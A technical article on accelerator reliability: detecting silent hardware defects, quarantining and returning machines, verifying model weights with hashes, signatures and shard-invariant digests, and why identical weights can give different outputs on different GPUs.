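1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of catching the defect, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05, which happens when n is about 3/p. A defect that shows once in 100 million runs (p = 10^−8) needs about 300 million runs. That takes 83 hours at one millisecond per run, or 139 days at Ripple's average of 40 milliseconds. Running the test on all of a GPU's processor blocks at once doesn't shorten this, because only the runs on the defective block count.

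Google has measured how often defective chips make errors. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators known to be defective. The checks covered 1% of the running time. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,090 hours. For defective CPUs running test programs, the median was 820,000.

These rates fit the evidence from training runs. If one accelerator in 1,000 is defective and makes errors at the median rate, the fleet produces 916 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours. The counts at ByteDance and Meta, which are probably too low, were about 510 and 280.

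The table shows the chance that a single test catches a defect, assuming that errors occur at random at a constant average rate.

| Average time between errors | 1-minute test | 1-hour test | 48-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 100 hours | 0.02% | 1% | 38% |
| 1,090 hours (Google's median for accelerators) | 0.002% | 0.09% | 4.3% |

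A two-day burn-in is good at finding chips that fail every hour, but it would miss about 96% of chips that fail at Google's median rate. If 1,000 in every million accelerators failed at that median rate, about 957 in every million that passed the burn-in would still be defective.

The same reasoning helps to choose the interval between tests. If d is the chance that one test catches a defect, the average time from the appearance of the defect to its detection is

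interval × (1/d − 1/2)

Testing for one minute every day takes the same total time as testing for 45 minutes every 45 days. If a defect causes an error every minute, the daily test finds it after about 1.1 days on average and the longer test after 22.5 days. If it causes an error every 1,000 hours, both schedules take about 164 years on average. Frequent short tests are therefore better for defects that often cause errors. For defects that rarely cause errors, only the total testing time matters, and no operator can set aside enough of it.

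The formula leaves out conditions such as heat. If a defect appears only once the chip is hot, a one-minute test may never find it, however often it runs. It makes sense to combine short tests every day or so with longer ones under full load during maintenance, and to rely on logs and checks of live work for defects these tests miss.

### Turning ordinary programs into tests

Another way to test more is to run more varied programs. Most programs make poor tests because nobody has a correct answer to compare with their results. In *ITHICA*, a Stanford and Google study, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a known answer by repeating individual operations. Where a program calculates a × b, their tool adds a second multiplication of the same numbers and an instruction that reports an error if the results differ.

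Comparing the two results can reveal a permanent defect even though both multiplications run on the same faulty hardware. The defects that escape factory tests usually depend on conditions such as the preceding instructions, the voltage and the temperature, which change slightly between the two multiplications. In 24% of the errors that the tool detected, both results were wrong but differed from each other.

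ITHICA also checks memory operations by reading values back. One version first removes the value from the processor's caches, so the second read comes from main memory. This version found defects that the others missed, but slows a program about 42-fold. The arithmetic checks slow a program 2.2-fold, or 1.6-fold if the tool compares only every eighth result.

Vavelidou and colleagues ran the tests on more than 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of service because of suspicious behaviour. They added ITHICA's checks to test programs that Google had already published, which have their own checks. ITHICA's checks found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 that the original checks found. Tests made from ordinary data-centre programs found another 11. The original checks found six servers that ITHICA's missed, possibly because the same instruction gave the same wrong answer every time.

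The 39% may not apply to a whole fleet, since every server in the study was already under suspicion. The results also cover only CPUs. Repeating operations may work on accelerators too, because the faulty GPU at ByteDance went wrong in only one of 50 identical runs, but this would still need to be measured.

For each of 22 servers in the study, only one test program found the defect, although other programs used the same failing instruction. In 13 of these cases, one of the other programs used that instruction more often than the one that found the defect. An operator with a fixed amount of test time should therefore run many different programs instead of repeating one that uses the suspect instruction heavily.

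### When to quarantine a machine

Google quarantines servers for three reasons: a customer complains about corrupted data, a screening test fails, or an analysis of crashes and hardware errors points to the machine. The threshold for quarantine should be different for each reason.

One wrong answer in a test with a known result is enough to conclude that a chip is probably defective. A cosmic ray can also make a healthy chip give a wrong answer, but a defect is a much more likely cause. A healthy chip with 10 FIT of undetected errors has a one in 100 million chance of giving a wrong answer in a one-hour test. A randomly chosen accelerator has about a one in 1.1 million chance of both having a defect (one in 1,000) and showing it within that hour at Google's median rate. The wrong answer is therefore about 90 times as likely to come from a defective chip. If the chip passed another thousand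 one-hour tests, this would only fall to about 37 times, because a defective chip has a 40% chance of passing them all.

A crash is weaker evidence, because software bugs cause crashes too. The evidence is much stronger when unrelated jobs crash on the same device but run normally on others. Large operators automate such decisions. Netflix, for example, combines several layers of GPU health checks with automatic repair, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026).

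### What a machine must pass to return

The evidence is against returning a quarantined machine to service just because it passes a retest. Vavelidou and colleagues set aside 20 servers that had each failed at least one earlier test, and ran over 2,000 hours of tests on each. Six of them never failed again.

Chip makers have the same difficulty. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those cases the vendor can't reproduce the fault. Some of these chips are probably healthy, because Google may return several chips from a failed system without knowing which one caused the failure. Others fail only with Google's full workload, which vendors often can't run.

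Suppose an operator considers a quarantined accelerator 50% likely to be defective, and the defect would cause an error every 1,090 hours on average. After 48 hours of tests without an error, the probability is still 49%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 3,200 hours, or more than four months. If the defect caused an error every 100 hours on average, about 12 days would be enough.

A machine should therefore return only after somebody has found and removed a cause, such as a faulty card, a bad cable or a firmware bug. Since the repair may have missed the real fault or introduced another, the machine should also pass:

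- the full acceptance test and burn-in, as if it were new
- the program and data that exposed the original fault, at a similar load and temperature
- a trial period on work whose results the operator can check or repeat

The operator should rerun the whole program that failed, not a short extract. When Vavelidou and colleagues ran the failing instructions in isolation, they reproduced the errors on only one server. Running the short blocks of code around those instructions reproduced errors on only one more server.

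If nobody finds a cause, replacing the accelerator is usually cheaper than investigating it. Google normally replaces it, but without a diagnosis, nobody learns how the defect got past the factory tests.

### Updates and damage that was already there

Refusing updates also carries risk, because updates repair faults. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta's training runs on its largest cluster averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Later changes, including firmware fixes, raised this average to more than 54,000. For a job on 20,000 GPUs, that still means an interruption about every 2.7 hours.

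An update can also expose existing problems and be blamed for them. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped automatically after six days because too many hosts in one zone had failed to restart cleanly. Those hosts had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, and the restart exposed the problem. The team changed the check to exclude hosts that were already unhealthy, then finished the rollout.

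Running the same health check before and after an update helps separate faults the update caused from faults the host already had. A host that fails both times already had the fault. If a host passes and then fails, the cause is harder to identify, because a defect that rarely produces errors may happen to appear for the first time after the update. The operator can compare the failure rate among updated hosts with the rate among similar hosts still waiting for the update. If failures rise across the updated group, the update is the likely cause. If one host fails and keeps failing after the operator restores the old version, its hardware is the more likely cause.

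Starting a rollout on a few hosts limits the damage from a faulty release but doesn't replace testing. According to Vashishtha, some failures appear only when hundreds of chips communicate under full load, or after hours of sustained work, so a small pilot can miss them. His team first runs each release for several days on dedicated test machines. It also installs the release and then restores the old version 20 times over four days, because some updates change settings that are hard to undo. The full rollout takes two weeks, and the team never updates two zones in a region on the same day.

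Expected results can change too. In one release, new firmware lowered each accelerator's power limit, and a training benchmark ran 5% slower and failed. The firmware team had expected the slowdown but hadn't told the people who set the threshold. The accelerators were healthy, but quarantining every slow machine would have removed them all.

### How much spare capacity this needs

The number of machines out of service equals the number removed per day times the days each stays out. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives Meta's planning figures for racks with 36 trays of two GPUs each. A tray fails once in 20,000 hours on average, and a repair takes 24 hours, so only 0.12% of trays are out at any time.

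The spare capacity has to be much larger than 0.12% because the GPUs in a rack work as a unit. With 36 trays per rack, about 4.3% of racks are missing at least one tray at any time. If the job needs all 72 GPUs in each rack, one missing tray makes the whole rack unusable. In that case, 8.6% of capacity has to be in spare racks, according to the model by Quirk and colleagues, which also includes faults that affect whole racks.

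Meta's alternative is to use 64 GPUs in each rack and keep eight as spares. This reduces the need for spare racks to 1.4%, but leaves 11.1% of the GPUs idle inside the working racks. More GPUs are idle in total, yet the cluster does about 2% more useful work because the working GPUs can run faster on the power the idle ones don't need. Meta has adopted this arrangement in its Prometheus cluster, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026).

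Quarantining suspect trays adds little to the average number missing from a rack. If one failed tray in ten looks suspicious enough to stay out for 30 days and the others return after one, the average time out rises from one day to 3.9 days, and the average number of missing trays per rack from 0.04 to 0.17. The eight spare GPUs can cover for four missing trays, and the chance that more than four are missing at once is about one in a million. An operator with such racks can therefore keep suspect trays out for a month.

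If a smaller operator has one eight-GPU server and no spare, quarantining the server stops all work, so the pressure to accept a passing retest is strong. The number of spare machines needed also depends on repair times and on how many failures share a cause, because a shared cause can disable many machines at once. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator for AI clusters, models both random and systematic failures to find when adding spare machines is no longer worth the cost.

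## Checking that the weights arrive and stay unchanged

The weights claim is that an accelerator uses the weights the developer approved. Comparing every byte of a 140-gigabyte model with the original on each machine would be slow, so engineers compare digests, which are short values computed from the data. But software usually reorders, pads, splits or rounds the weights on the way to the chip, so their digest no longer matches that of the approved file.

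### From the approved file to the running model

A full procedure has six steps:

1. Hash and sign the files that passed the final evaluation.
2. When the files arrive, verify the signature and every file's hash before any program converts them.
3. Compute a digest for each tensor (an array of weights), covering its name, shape and number format as well as its values.
4. After the copy into accelerator memory, compute the digests again from that memory.
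5. Repeat the check at fixed intervals while the model runs.
6. If a digest doesn't match, stop using that copy, find the cause and reload.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for the first two steps. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers). According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signing library can hash whole or split files.

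NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue just before publishing them. That signature can't show whether the files changed between evaluation and signing, so the developer should also record the files' hashes when they are evaluated.

An intact file can still be the wrong version. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used Pythia, a family of language models published with many checkpoints from training. Its software hashed every checkpoint and required different training steps to have different hashes. One copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check because files labelled as different checkpoints contained identical weights. Comparing each file only with its own published hash could have missed this error.

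A program that hashes a file on disk and then opens it again to load it may also load different bytes from the ones it checked. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, treat this gap between check and use as something attackers could exploit, but a disk error during the second read could also go undetected. It is safer to hash the bytes already in memory and copy those same bytes to the accelerator, where step 4 checks them again.

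TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, gives only general advice on protecting parameters. It recommends configuration control throughout a model's life, including records of origin and access rights. It also recommends attention to properties such as integrity and completeness in training and at run time. Because it doesn't specify a type of digest or a checking interval, developers have to choose and justify their own.

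### What each kind of check detects

A parity bit is a single check bit for a whole word, like the extra one in error-correcting codes, so it misses double flips.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as a long binary number and divides it by a fixed divisor, with exclusive-or in place of subtraction. The sender appends the remainder. With data 1101 and divisor 1011, dividing 1101000 leaves 001, so the sender transmits 1101001. The receiver divides that word by 1011 and gets 0. If the third bit flips in transit, the word becomes 1111001, the remainder is 110, and the receiver can request the data again.

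The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. But someone who replaces a file can also replace a digest stored beside it. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable, because only the holder of the private key can sign a file and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

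| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parity bit | Any odd number of flipped bits | Any even number |
| 32-bit CRC | Any error within 32 consecutive bits, and all but about one in 4.3 billion random larger errors | Deliberate changes |
| SHA-256 hash | In practice, any change to the data | Replacement of both the data and the hash |
| Signature | In practice, any change by someone without the private key | Mistakes already in the data when the owner signed |

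A CRC or a fast non-cryptographic hash of 64 bits or more is usually enough to detect accidental errors. Cryptographic hashes and signatures take longer, but they are worth using when the file comes from outside or somebody might alter it.

### Transfers between blocks on one chip

Suppose the neural processor in a car's main chip needs weights from main memory. A direct memory access (DMA) engine, which copies data without occupying the CPU, fetches the weights, and an on-chip network carries them to the neural processor's own small memory. Error correction may protect both memories, and parity checks may protect the network, but these protections still leave gaps along the path.

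The DMA engine checks each word it receives, discards the old check bits and holds the word unprotected in a buffer until it computes new check bits for the next part of the path. If a bit flips in the buffer, the new check bits match the wrong value, as they do after a faulty multiplication.

A transfer can also fail with every word intact:

- The DMA engine copies too few bytes, or copies them to the wrong address.
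- The network delivers two packets in the wrong order.
- The newest bytes are still in the processor's cache, so the accelerator reads old ones from main memory.
- A program reuses a shared buffer before the accelerator has finished reading it.

The remedy for all of these is an end-to-end check, in which software computes a digest of the weights at their source and checks it at their final location, regardless of how the links are protected. The digest should also cover each tensor's name, version and position, because correct data in the wrong place are still an error. Loading new weights into a second buffer, and switching to it only after the digest matches, prevents the accelerator from using an incomplete copy.

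Some accelerators don't let the host read their private memory. An engineer may still be able to read the weights through the multipliers by setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes the layer output one column of its weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 runs. The method is exact only if the engineer can switch off any later step that rounds or limits the output. A wrong value may also come from a faulty multiplier rather than a wrong weight.

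Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, note that GPU makers have begun adding error correction to memories and data paths, but don't always make their safety features fully public. The published details may therefore not show which buffers hold data without check bits. A buyer should ask the supplier, and use an end-to-end digest if the supplier can't answer.

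### When the bytes change on purpose

Most conversions change the bytes without damaging the model. The right check depends on whether somebody can undo the change exactly.

| Change | What happens | Exactly reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Rows or blocks move to suit the multipliers | Yes |
| Padding | The software adds zeros to reach a convenient size | Yes |
| Sharding | Several chips each receive part of a tensor | Yes |
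| Quantisation | Each weight rounds to a value in a smaller format | No |
| Compilation | A compiler merges weights with other constants and packs them with instructions | Sometimes |

Mistakes in these steps can be silent. *Orion* (2026), which runs language models on Apple's Neural Engine, describes a program that wrote weight files in the wrong layout. The files loaded without an error but contained garbage. The repaired software checks for infinities and NaN values after loading, but this is a weak check because garbage can also be ordinary numbers. The debugging guide for slime, a framework for reinforcement learning, warns of a similar fault. If the list of tensors to leave unquantised is wrong, the weights of a mixture-of-experts router can silently become zeros, which a search for NaN would also miss.

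One remedy is to convert the model once on a trusted machine, then hash and sign the result. The signed record should include the hash of the original, the converter's version and its settings. Every device can then check that its bytes match exactly. The drawback is that each combination of chip, number format and sharding needs its own digest. Spoczynski and Melara point out that every round of fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning also requires a new measurement and signature.

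A trusted machine can still have a faulty processor core. Repeating the conversion on a second machine and comparing the bytes guards against this, if the conversion always gives the same result. That is realistic for the MXFP8 format. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, ran two separate quantisation programs on all 252 linear weight matrices of the model Qwen3-8B, and the results agreed in every byte. But some compilers choose routines by timing them, so two correct builds can differ. In that case, the developer should sign one build and send it to every device.

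Reversing a conversion with independently written software can reveal a bug in the converter, whereas repeating the conversion doesn't, because both runs contain the bug. For reordering, padding and sharding, the reversed result should match the original in every byte, apart from known exceptions. vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync* describes a harmless exception, in which converting a model between the training and inference formats and back can lose padding rows in the vocabulary table.

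After quantisation, the reversed weights can only be close to the originals. With ordinary rounding, each should be within half a step of its original value. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0537 becomes the integer 5, which stands for 0.05. The error is 0.0037, within the limit of 0.005. If the lowest bit of the integer then flips, 5 becomes 4, the error grows to 0.0137 and the check fails. The check would catch nearly every flipped bit in an integer weight in the same way.

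An unnecessarily large scale passes the half-step test because it also enlarges the permitted error, so the engineer has to check the scales separately. Some methods also change weights before rounding them. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rotating a language model's weights before quantising them to 8-bit and 4-bit formats. A rotated weight no longer corresponds to any single original weight, so a reverse check must also undo the rotation. For such models, a signed conversion is a more practical check.

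### A tensor split between two chips

The third remedy is a digest that stays the same however the software divides the tensor. Take this tensor of eight weights:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

The file stores the rows one after the other, as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. Chip A needs columns 1 and 2, so it holds 3, 1, 5, 9. Chip B needs columns 3 and 4, so it holds 4, 1, 2, 6. Joining the two shards gives 3, 1, 5, 9, 4, 1, 2, 6. The SHA-256 hash of this sequence differs from the file's, although every weight is correct.

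A plain sum ignores order. The shards add up to 18 and 13, which gives 31, the same as the whole tensor. If the loader swaps the shards, the total is still 31, but the model is wrong. For the inputs 1, 2, 0, 0, the chips should output 5 and 23, but with the shards swapped they output 6 and 14.

PyTorch's built-in function *torch.hash_tensor* has the same weakness. It combines all elements of a tensor with exclusive-or, which ignores order, so combining the results from both chips would miss the swap. Two equal values also cancel each other out.

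Multiplying each weight by its position in the original tensor fixes the example. Numbering the positions from 1 to 8 along the rows gives

3×1 + 1×2 + 4×3 + 1×4 + 5×5 + 9×6 + 2×7 + 6×8 = 162

Chip A covers positions 1, 2, 5 and 6 and computes 84. Chip B computes 78, so the total is again 162. After the shards are swapped, chip A computes 52 and chip B computes 120, so the total is 172 and the check fails. Each chip must use the positions where it will apply the weights. If it used position labels that travelled with the shards, the check would still pass after a swap.

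Errors can still cancel in this simple sum. Adding 2 to the weight at position 1 and subtracting 1 from the weight at position 2 leaves 162 unchanged. A practical version first scrambles each weight into a large number:

digest = sum of h(tensor name, position, value), modulo 2^64

The function h turns its inputs into a 64-bit number that looks random. A random error leaves the total unchanged about once in 1.8 × 10^19 cases. The total is long enough to protect against accidental errors but too short to protect against an attacker. If several chips hold copies of the same weights, the host should check every copy but include only one in the total. The total leaves out padding, so a separate check should confirm that the padding is zero. A NaN there can spoil the output, because NaN times zero is NaN.

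Alternatively, the developer can hash fixed tiles of the tensor, each with its name and coordinates. The tiles must be small enough that no planned sharding cuts through one. Spoczynski and Melara arrange such hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and the root covers the whole model. With 1,024 tiles, a chip can check one tile against a signed root using ten other hashes, and changing one tile means recomputing only the hashes above it. Quantisation changes both the tile hashes and the sums, so the developer has to compute them from the quantised weights.

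### Rechecking during operation

Error correction repairs most flipped bits in protected memory. A periodic check of the weights can detect stray writes by a faulty program, address errors and flips that error correction misses. The check matters most where memory has no error correction.

Reading the weights takes little time. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 GB. At 2 TB/s, reading it takes 0.07 seconds, or under 0.002% of an hour. Hashing takes longer:

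| Method | Assumed speed | Time for 140 GB | Share of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 2,000 GB/s | 0.07 s | 0.002% |
| Fast hashing on a GPU | 1,000 GB/s | 0.14 s | 0.004% |
| Slower hashing on a GPU | 200 GB/s | 0.7 s | 0.02% |
| Hashing on the host's processor | 2 GB/s | 70 s | 1.9% |

The GPU speeds are within the range of hundreds to thousands of gigabytes per second that NVIDIA gives for its own hashing library. The library reaches these speeds by computing thousands of hashes at once. A single SHA-256 hash has to process its data in order, so the program must divide the weights into many pieces, hash the pieces in parallel, and then hash the list of results.

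Spoczynski and Melara state that hashing 100 GB on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. Elsewhere they estimate 50–100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is only 36–72 seconds per 100 GB. At either speed, hourly checks are much slower on the host than on the GPU. The host should still make the final comparison, so that a faulty accelerator doesn't check its own digest.

The time between checks determines how many answers are in doubt when a check fails. If a server gives 100 answers per second and checks its weights every hour, a failed check can put up to 360,000 answers in doubt. Checking every minute reduces that to 6,000 and, at 200 GB/s, would take 1.2% of the server's time. The server can also check one-sixtieth of the weights each minute, which avoids a long pause but still takes an hour to cover them all.

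In a car, the interval between checks has to fit within the fault-tolerant time. Reading a camera network's 50 MB of weights takes 1 millisecond at 50 GB/s, so if hashing is as fast as reading, the check fits easily into an 8-millisecond gap between frames.

Researchers have also built checks into the model's normal work, mostly to detect attacks. *RADAR* (2021) divides each layer's weights into groups, taking the members from places far apart, and computes a 2-bit signature for each group. It keeps the correct signatures in on-chip memory and checks each chunk of weights as the program fetches it. *HASHTAG* (2021) instead checks selected layers. Its own comparison gives these results for two image classifiers on an ARM processor:

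| Network | Scheme | Attacks detected | Extra storage | Extra run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | RADAR | 97.5% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG | 100% | 0.5 KB | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18 | RADAR | 96.2% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |
| ResNet-18 | HASHTAG | 100% | 1.8 KB | 0.01% |

These detection rates don't apply to random faults. HASHTAG stores about 257 bytes per checked layer, so half a kilobyte covers only about two layers of ResNet-20, and HASHTAG misses random flips in the others. RADAR covers more of the weights, but a signature with four possible values can't reflect every change. Checking a full digest at intervals covers random faults better but detects them later.

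*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in hardware, between the weight memory and the multipliers. In a design with an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers, the checker detected every single-bit flip. It added 0.41% to the chip area and 0.63% to dynamic power, without delaying the calculation. It needs no extra memory because it stores its check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive weights.

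Hiding the check bits changes the stored bytes, so the developer has to do it before computing the final digest and then test the model's accuracy again. SANAI can also correct errors, and kept accuracy within about one percentage point with 12% of bits flipped. But in that test, errors occurred only in the protected layers and never in the weights that hold the check bits, whereas random faults in a real memory could affect both.

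### Frequent updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, inference machines generate answers with the current weights, training machines use these answers to improve the weights, and the new weights go back to the inference machines. This happens too often for a person to sign each version by hand. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose training system sent out new weights after every training step. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes cutting the update time for a trillion-parameter model from 53 seconds to 7.2. Each receiving GPU holds about 32 GB of the weights, so hashing them at 200 GB/s would add 0.16 seconds, or about 2%, to the update time.

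Zhang's study shows that a successful transfer does not guarantee a correct update. While setting up a system on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, Zhang found seven faults in weight updates. Five were silent, meaning the job finished normally and logged its measurements as usual. In one case, the inference program made a rearranged copy of the scale factors when it first loaded the model. Updates replaced the original scales but not the copy, which the GPU routine was still reading, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. A similar fault with the weights of a mixture-of-experts model had a much smaller effect, and the general alarm for bad output missed it.

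A digest of the received weights would have matched in both cases because those weights were correct, so the check has to cover the copy that the calculation reads. LMSYS points out that for some models, the inference program also computes tensors after loading and doesn't include them in its list of named parameters, so a digest based on that list would leave them out.

Zhang used two further checks. The first ran a small layer on random inputs during each update and compared the result with a slower reference calculation. The relative error was about 0.05 for a healthy expert layer and 1.74 for the faulty one. This check can't detect wrong weights, because both calculations use the same weights. The second check compared the bytes of the inference program's weights, the rearranged copy and the training program's own quantised weights. It found no differences in about 600 MB of weights from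 three of the model's 36 layers. Zhang also confirmed that training had changed 0.84% of the bytes, including some in every matrix, so the second check would have detected old weights.

In another of the seven faults, a monitoring check ran but printed nothing because other software had changed the logging settings. The lack of an alarm therefore proves little unless each check also reports when it passes.

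Sending only the changes saves time but creates new ways to fail. *Delta Weight Sync* (2026), part of the documentation for verl, another training framework, states that over 99% of the bytes in 16-bit weights typically stay the same from one step to the next. One method sends the exclusive-or of the old and new bytes. If the old value is 0101 and the new one is 0111, the sender transmits 0010. The receiver gets 0111 by combining 0010 with its old value using exclusive-or, but applying 0010 a second time brings back 0101. The new value will also be wrong if the receiver's old value was wrong.

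A checksum of the transmitted changes would miss both errors. The design in vLLM's document sends a checksum of each tensor's complete new state, and the receiver rejects updates that arrive out of order. This checksum covers a file on the receiving machine. The inference program then loads that file into GPU memory, where the copy still needs its own check. The document accompanies software called vime, which currently blocks this update mode.

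An update must also take effect everywhere at once. *WeightBridge* (2026) requires all workers that run one copy of a model to switch at the same step. If chip A has version 8 and chip B still has version 7, each chip's digest matches a genuine version, but the model is a mixture of the two. The host should compare version numbers as well as digests. The system in the Laguna report pauses generation during an update and clears the KV cache, because the old weights produced the cached values.

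### What to do when a digest doesn't match

The operator should stop sending work to the affected copy and compute the digest again. If it now matches, the stored weights are probably intact and the error occurred while the chip was reading or hashing them. Doran and Veljanovska propose repeating a failed operation and reporting only persistent failures. This works for an error caused by a single particle strike, but the operator should still log the first mismatch, because a chip with an intermittent fault may also pass the second time.

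If the mismatch persists, the operator should save the bad tensor before reloading, because the differences from the correct one can point to the cause:

| Difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One bit in one weight | A memory fault |
| A whole row or block | An address error or an incomplete copy |
| All zeros | A tensor that never loaded, or a wrong conversion setting |
| Correct values in the wrong places | A sharding or layout error |
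| The same difference on every machine | A faulty conversion, or a wrong reference digest |

The replacement weights should come from a verified file, and the operator should check them again once they are in accelerator memory. Copying from a neighbouring machine is faster but can spread the fault if nobody has checked that machine. If the mismatch returns on the same device, the operator should quarantine that device. If it appears on every device, replacing hardware won't help, and the operator should go back to the previous release. The operator should also regenerate any answers given since the last successful check, or at least issue a warning about them.

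In reinforcement learning, a machine that receives corrupted weights can skip them instead of downloading them again. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model with the help of contributors' machines around the world. Each machine downloaded the new weights in pieces, reassembled them and computed a SHA-256 hash. If the hash was wrong, the machine discarded the weights and tried the next version, because the old one would probably be out of date before a second download finished.

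When a car detects a fault in its weights, it has to switch to its backup system before reloading them, because the reload can take too long. Reloading 50 MB of weights from flash storage at 400 MB/s takes 125 milliseconds. If the car checks the weights every 100 milliseconds, up to 225 milliseconds can pass between the fault and the end of the reload. That is too long if a wrong result becomes dangerous after 200 milliseconds.

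## Checking that the same weights give the same results on different chips

Two accelerators with the same weights and input can give different outputs, so an engineer comparing them has to distinguish normal rounding differences from faults.

### Why the order of additions matters

FP32 keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10^8 gives 10^8 again. The result of a sum therefore depends on its order:

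(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

BF16 has the same problem with much smaller numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 0.0078 higher, and adding less than half of that gap to 1 has no effect. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 then gives about 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

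Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of up to thousands of products. A GPU often splits this sum into parts, calculates them in parallel and then adds the results. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that how the GPU splits the sum depends on the size of the matrices, which depends on the batch size (how many requests the server processes together). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and an idle one.

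According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this is the main reason language models give varying answers even with random word choice switched off. The unpredictable timing of parallel cores, a common explanation, matters only if the cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Such "atomic" additions are rare when a model is answering prompts. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found them only in certain routines that unpack integer weights.

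### Differences between chips and compilers

Many chips can multiply and add in one fused operation, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, suppose a chip calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 with three significant digits. Separate operations round the product 1.5129 to 1.51 and give 0, while a fused operation gives 0.0029. Which version runs often depends on the compiler.

Matrix units also round in their own ways. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that NVIDIA's units don't follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and that results differ between GPU generations. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found the same for AMD. In FP16, AMD's MI100 adds four products exactly and then rounds once. NVIDIA's A100 aligns the products to the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't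 fit. The calculation

10^4 × 10^4 + 1 × 1 − 10^4 × 10^4

should therefore give 1 on the MI100 and 0 on the A100, and no software setting can make the two matrix units agree.

A chip may not use the number format the programmer asked for. Recent NVIDIA GPUs typically run FP32 matrix multiplications in TF32, which rounds the inputs to 10 mantissa bits instead of 23. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, warn that switching TF32 off in the main framework doesn't switch it off in every routine. Older chips also lack some formats. For example, NVIDIA's T4 has no BF16 hardware, so a BF16 test there would measure software emulation (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026). If an accelerator can't run an operation, the software may move it to the host's processor, which rounds differently.

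Compilers that choose routines by timing them add further differences. When Cooper and colleagues ran one compiler's timing search on three GPU models, it chose the same routine on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one shape. Software updates can also change results. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed a language model's intermediate values by 1–5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the same type of GPU.

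### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Tiny differences matter when two possible tokens have almost the same probability. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word, so the two answers diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

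Yuan and colleagues measured how test scores varied with the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across 12 set-ups. In FP32, its accuracy did not vary. The competition has 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. Different output text or a small change in score is therefore poor evidence of a fault.

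### When results can match bit for bit

Cankaya found that two NVIDIA GPUs give identical results, down to the last bit, if the following are the same:

- the GPU model
- the weights, in the same number format
- the software versions and routines
- the way the software splits each layer's calculations among GPUs
- the batch size at each step

The software must also avoid atomic additions. Separate A100 cards rented from two cloud companies met these conditions and agreed exactly.

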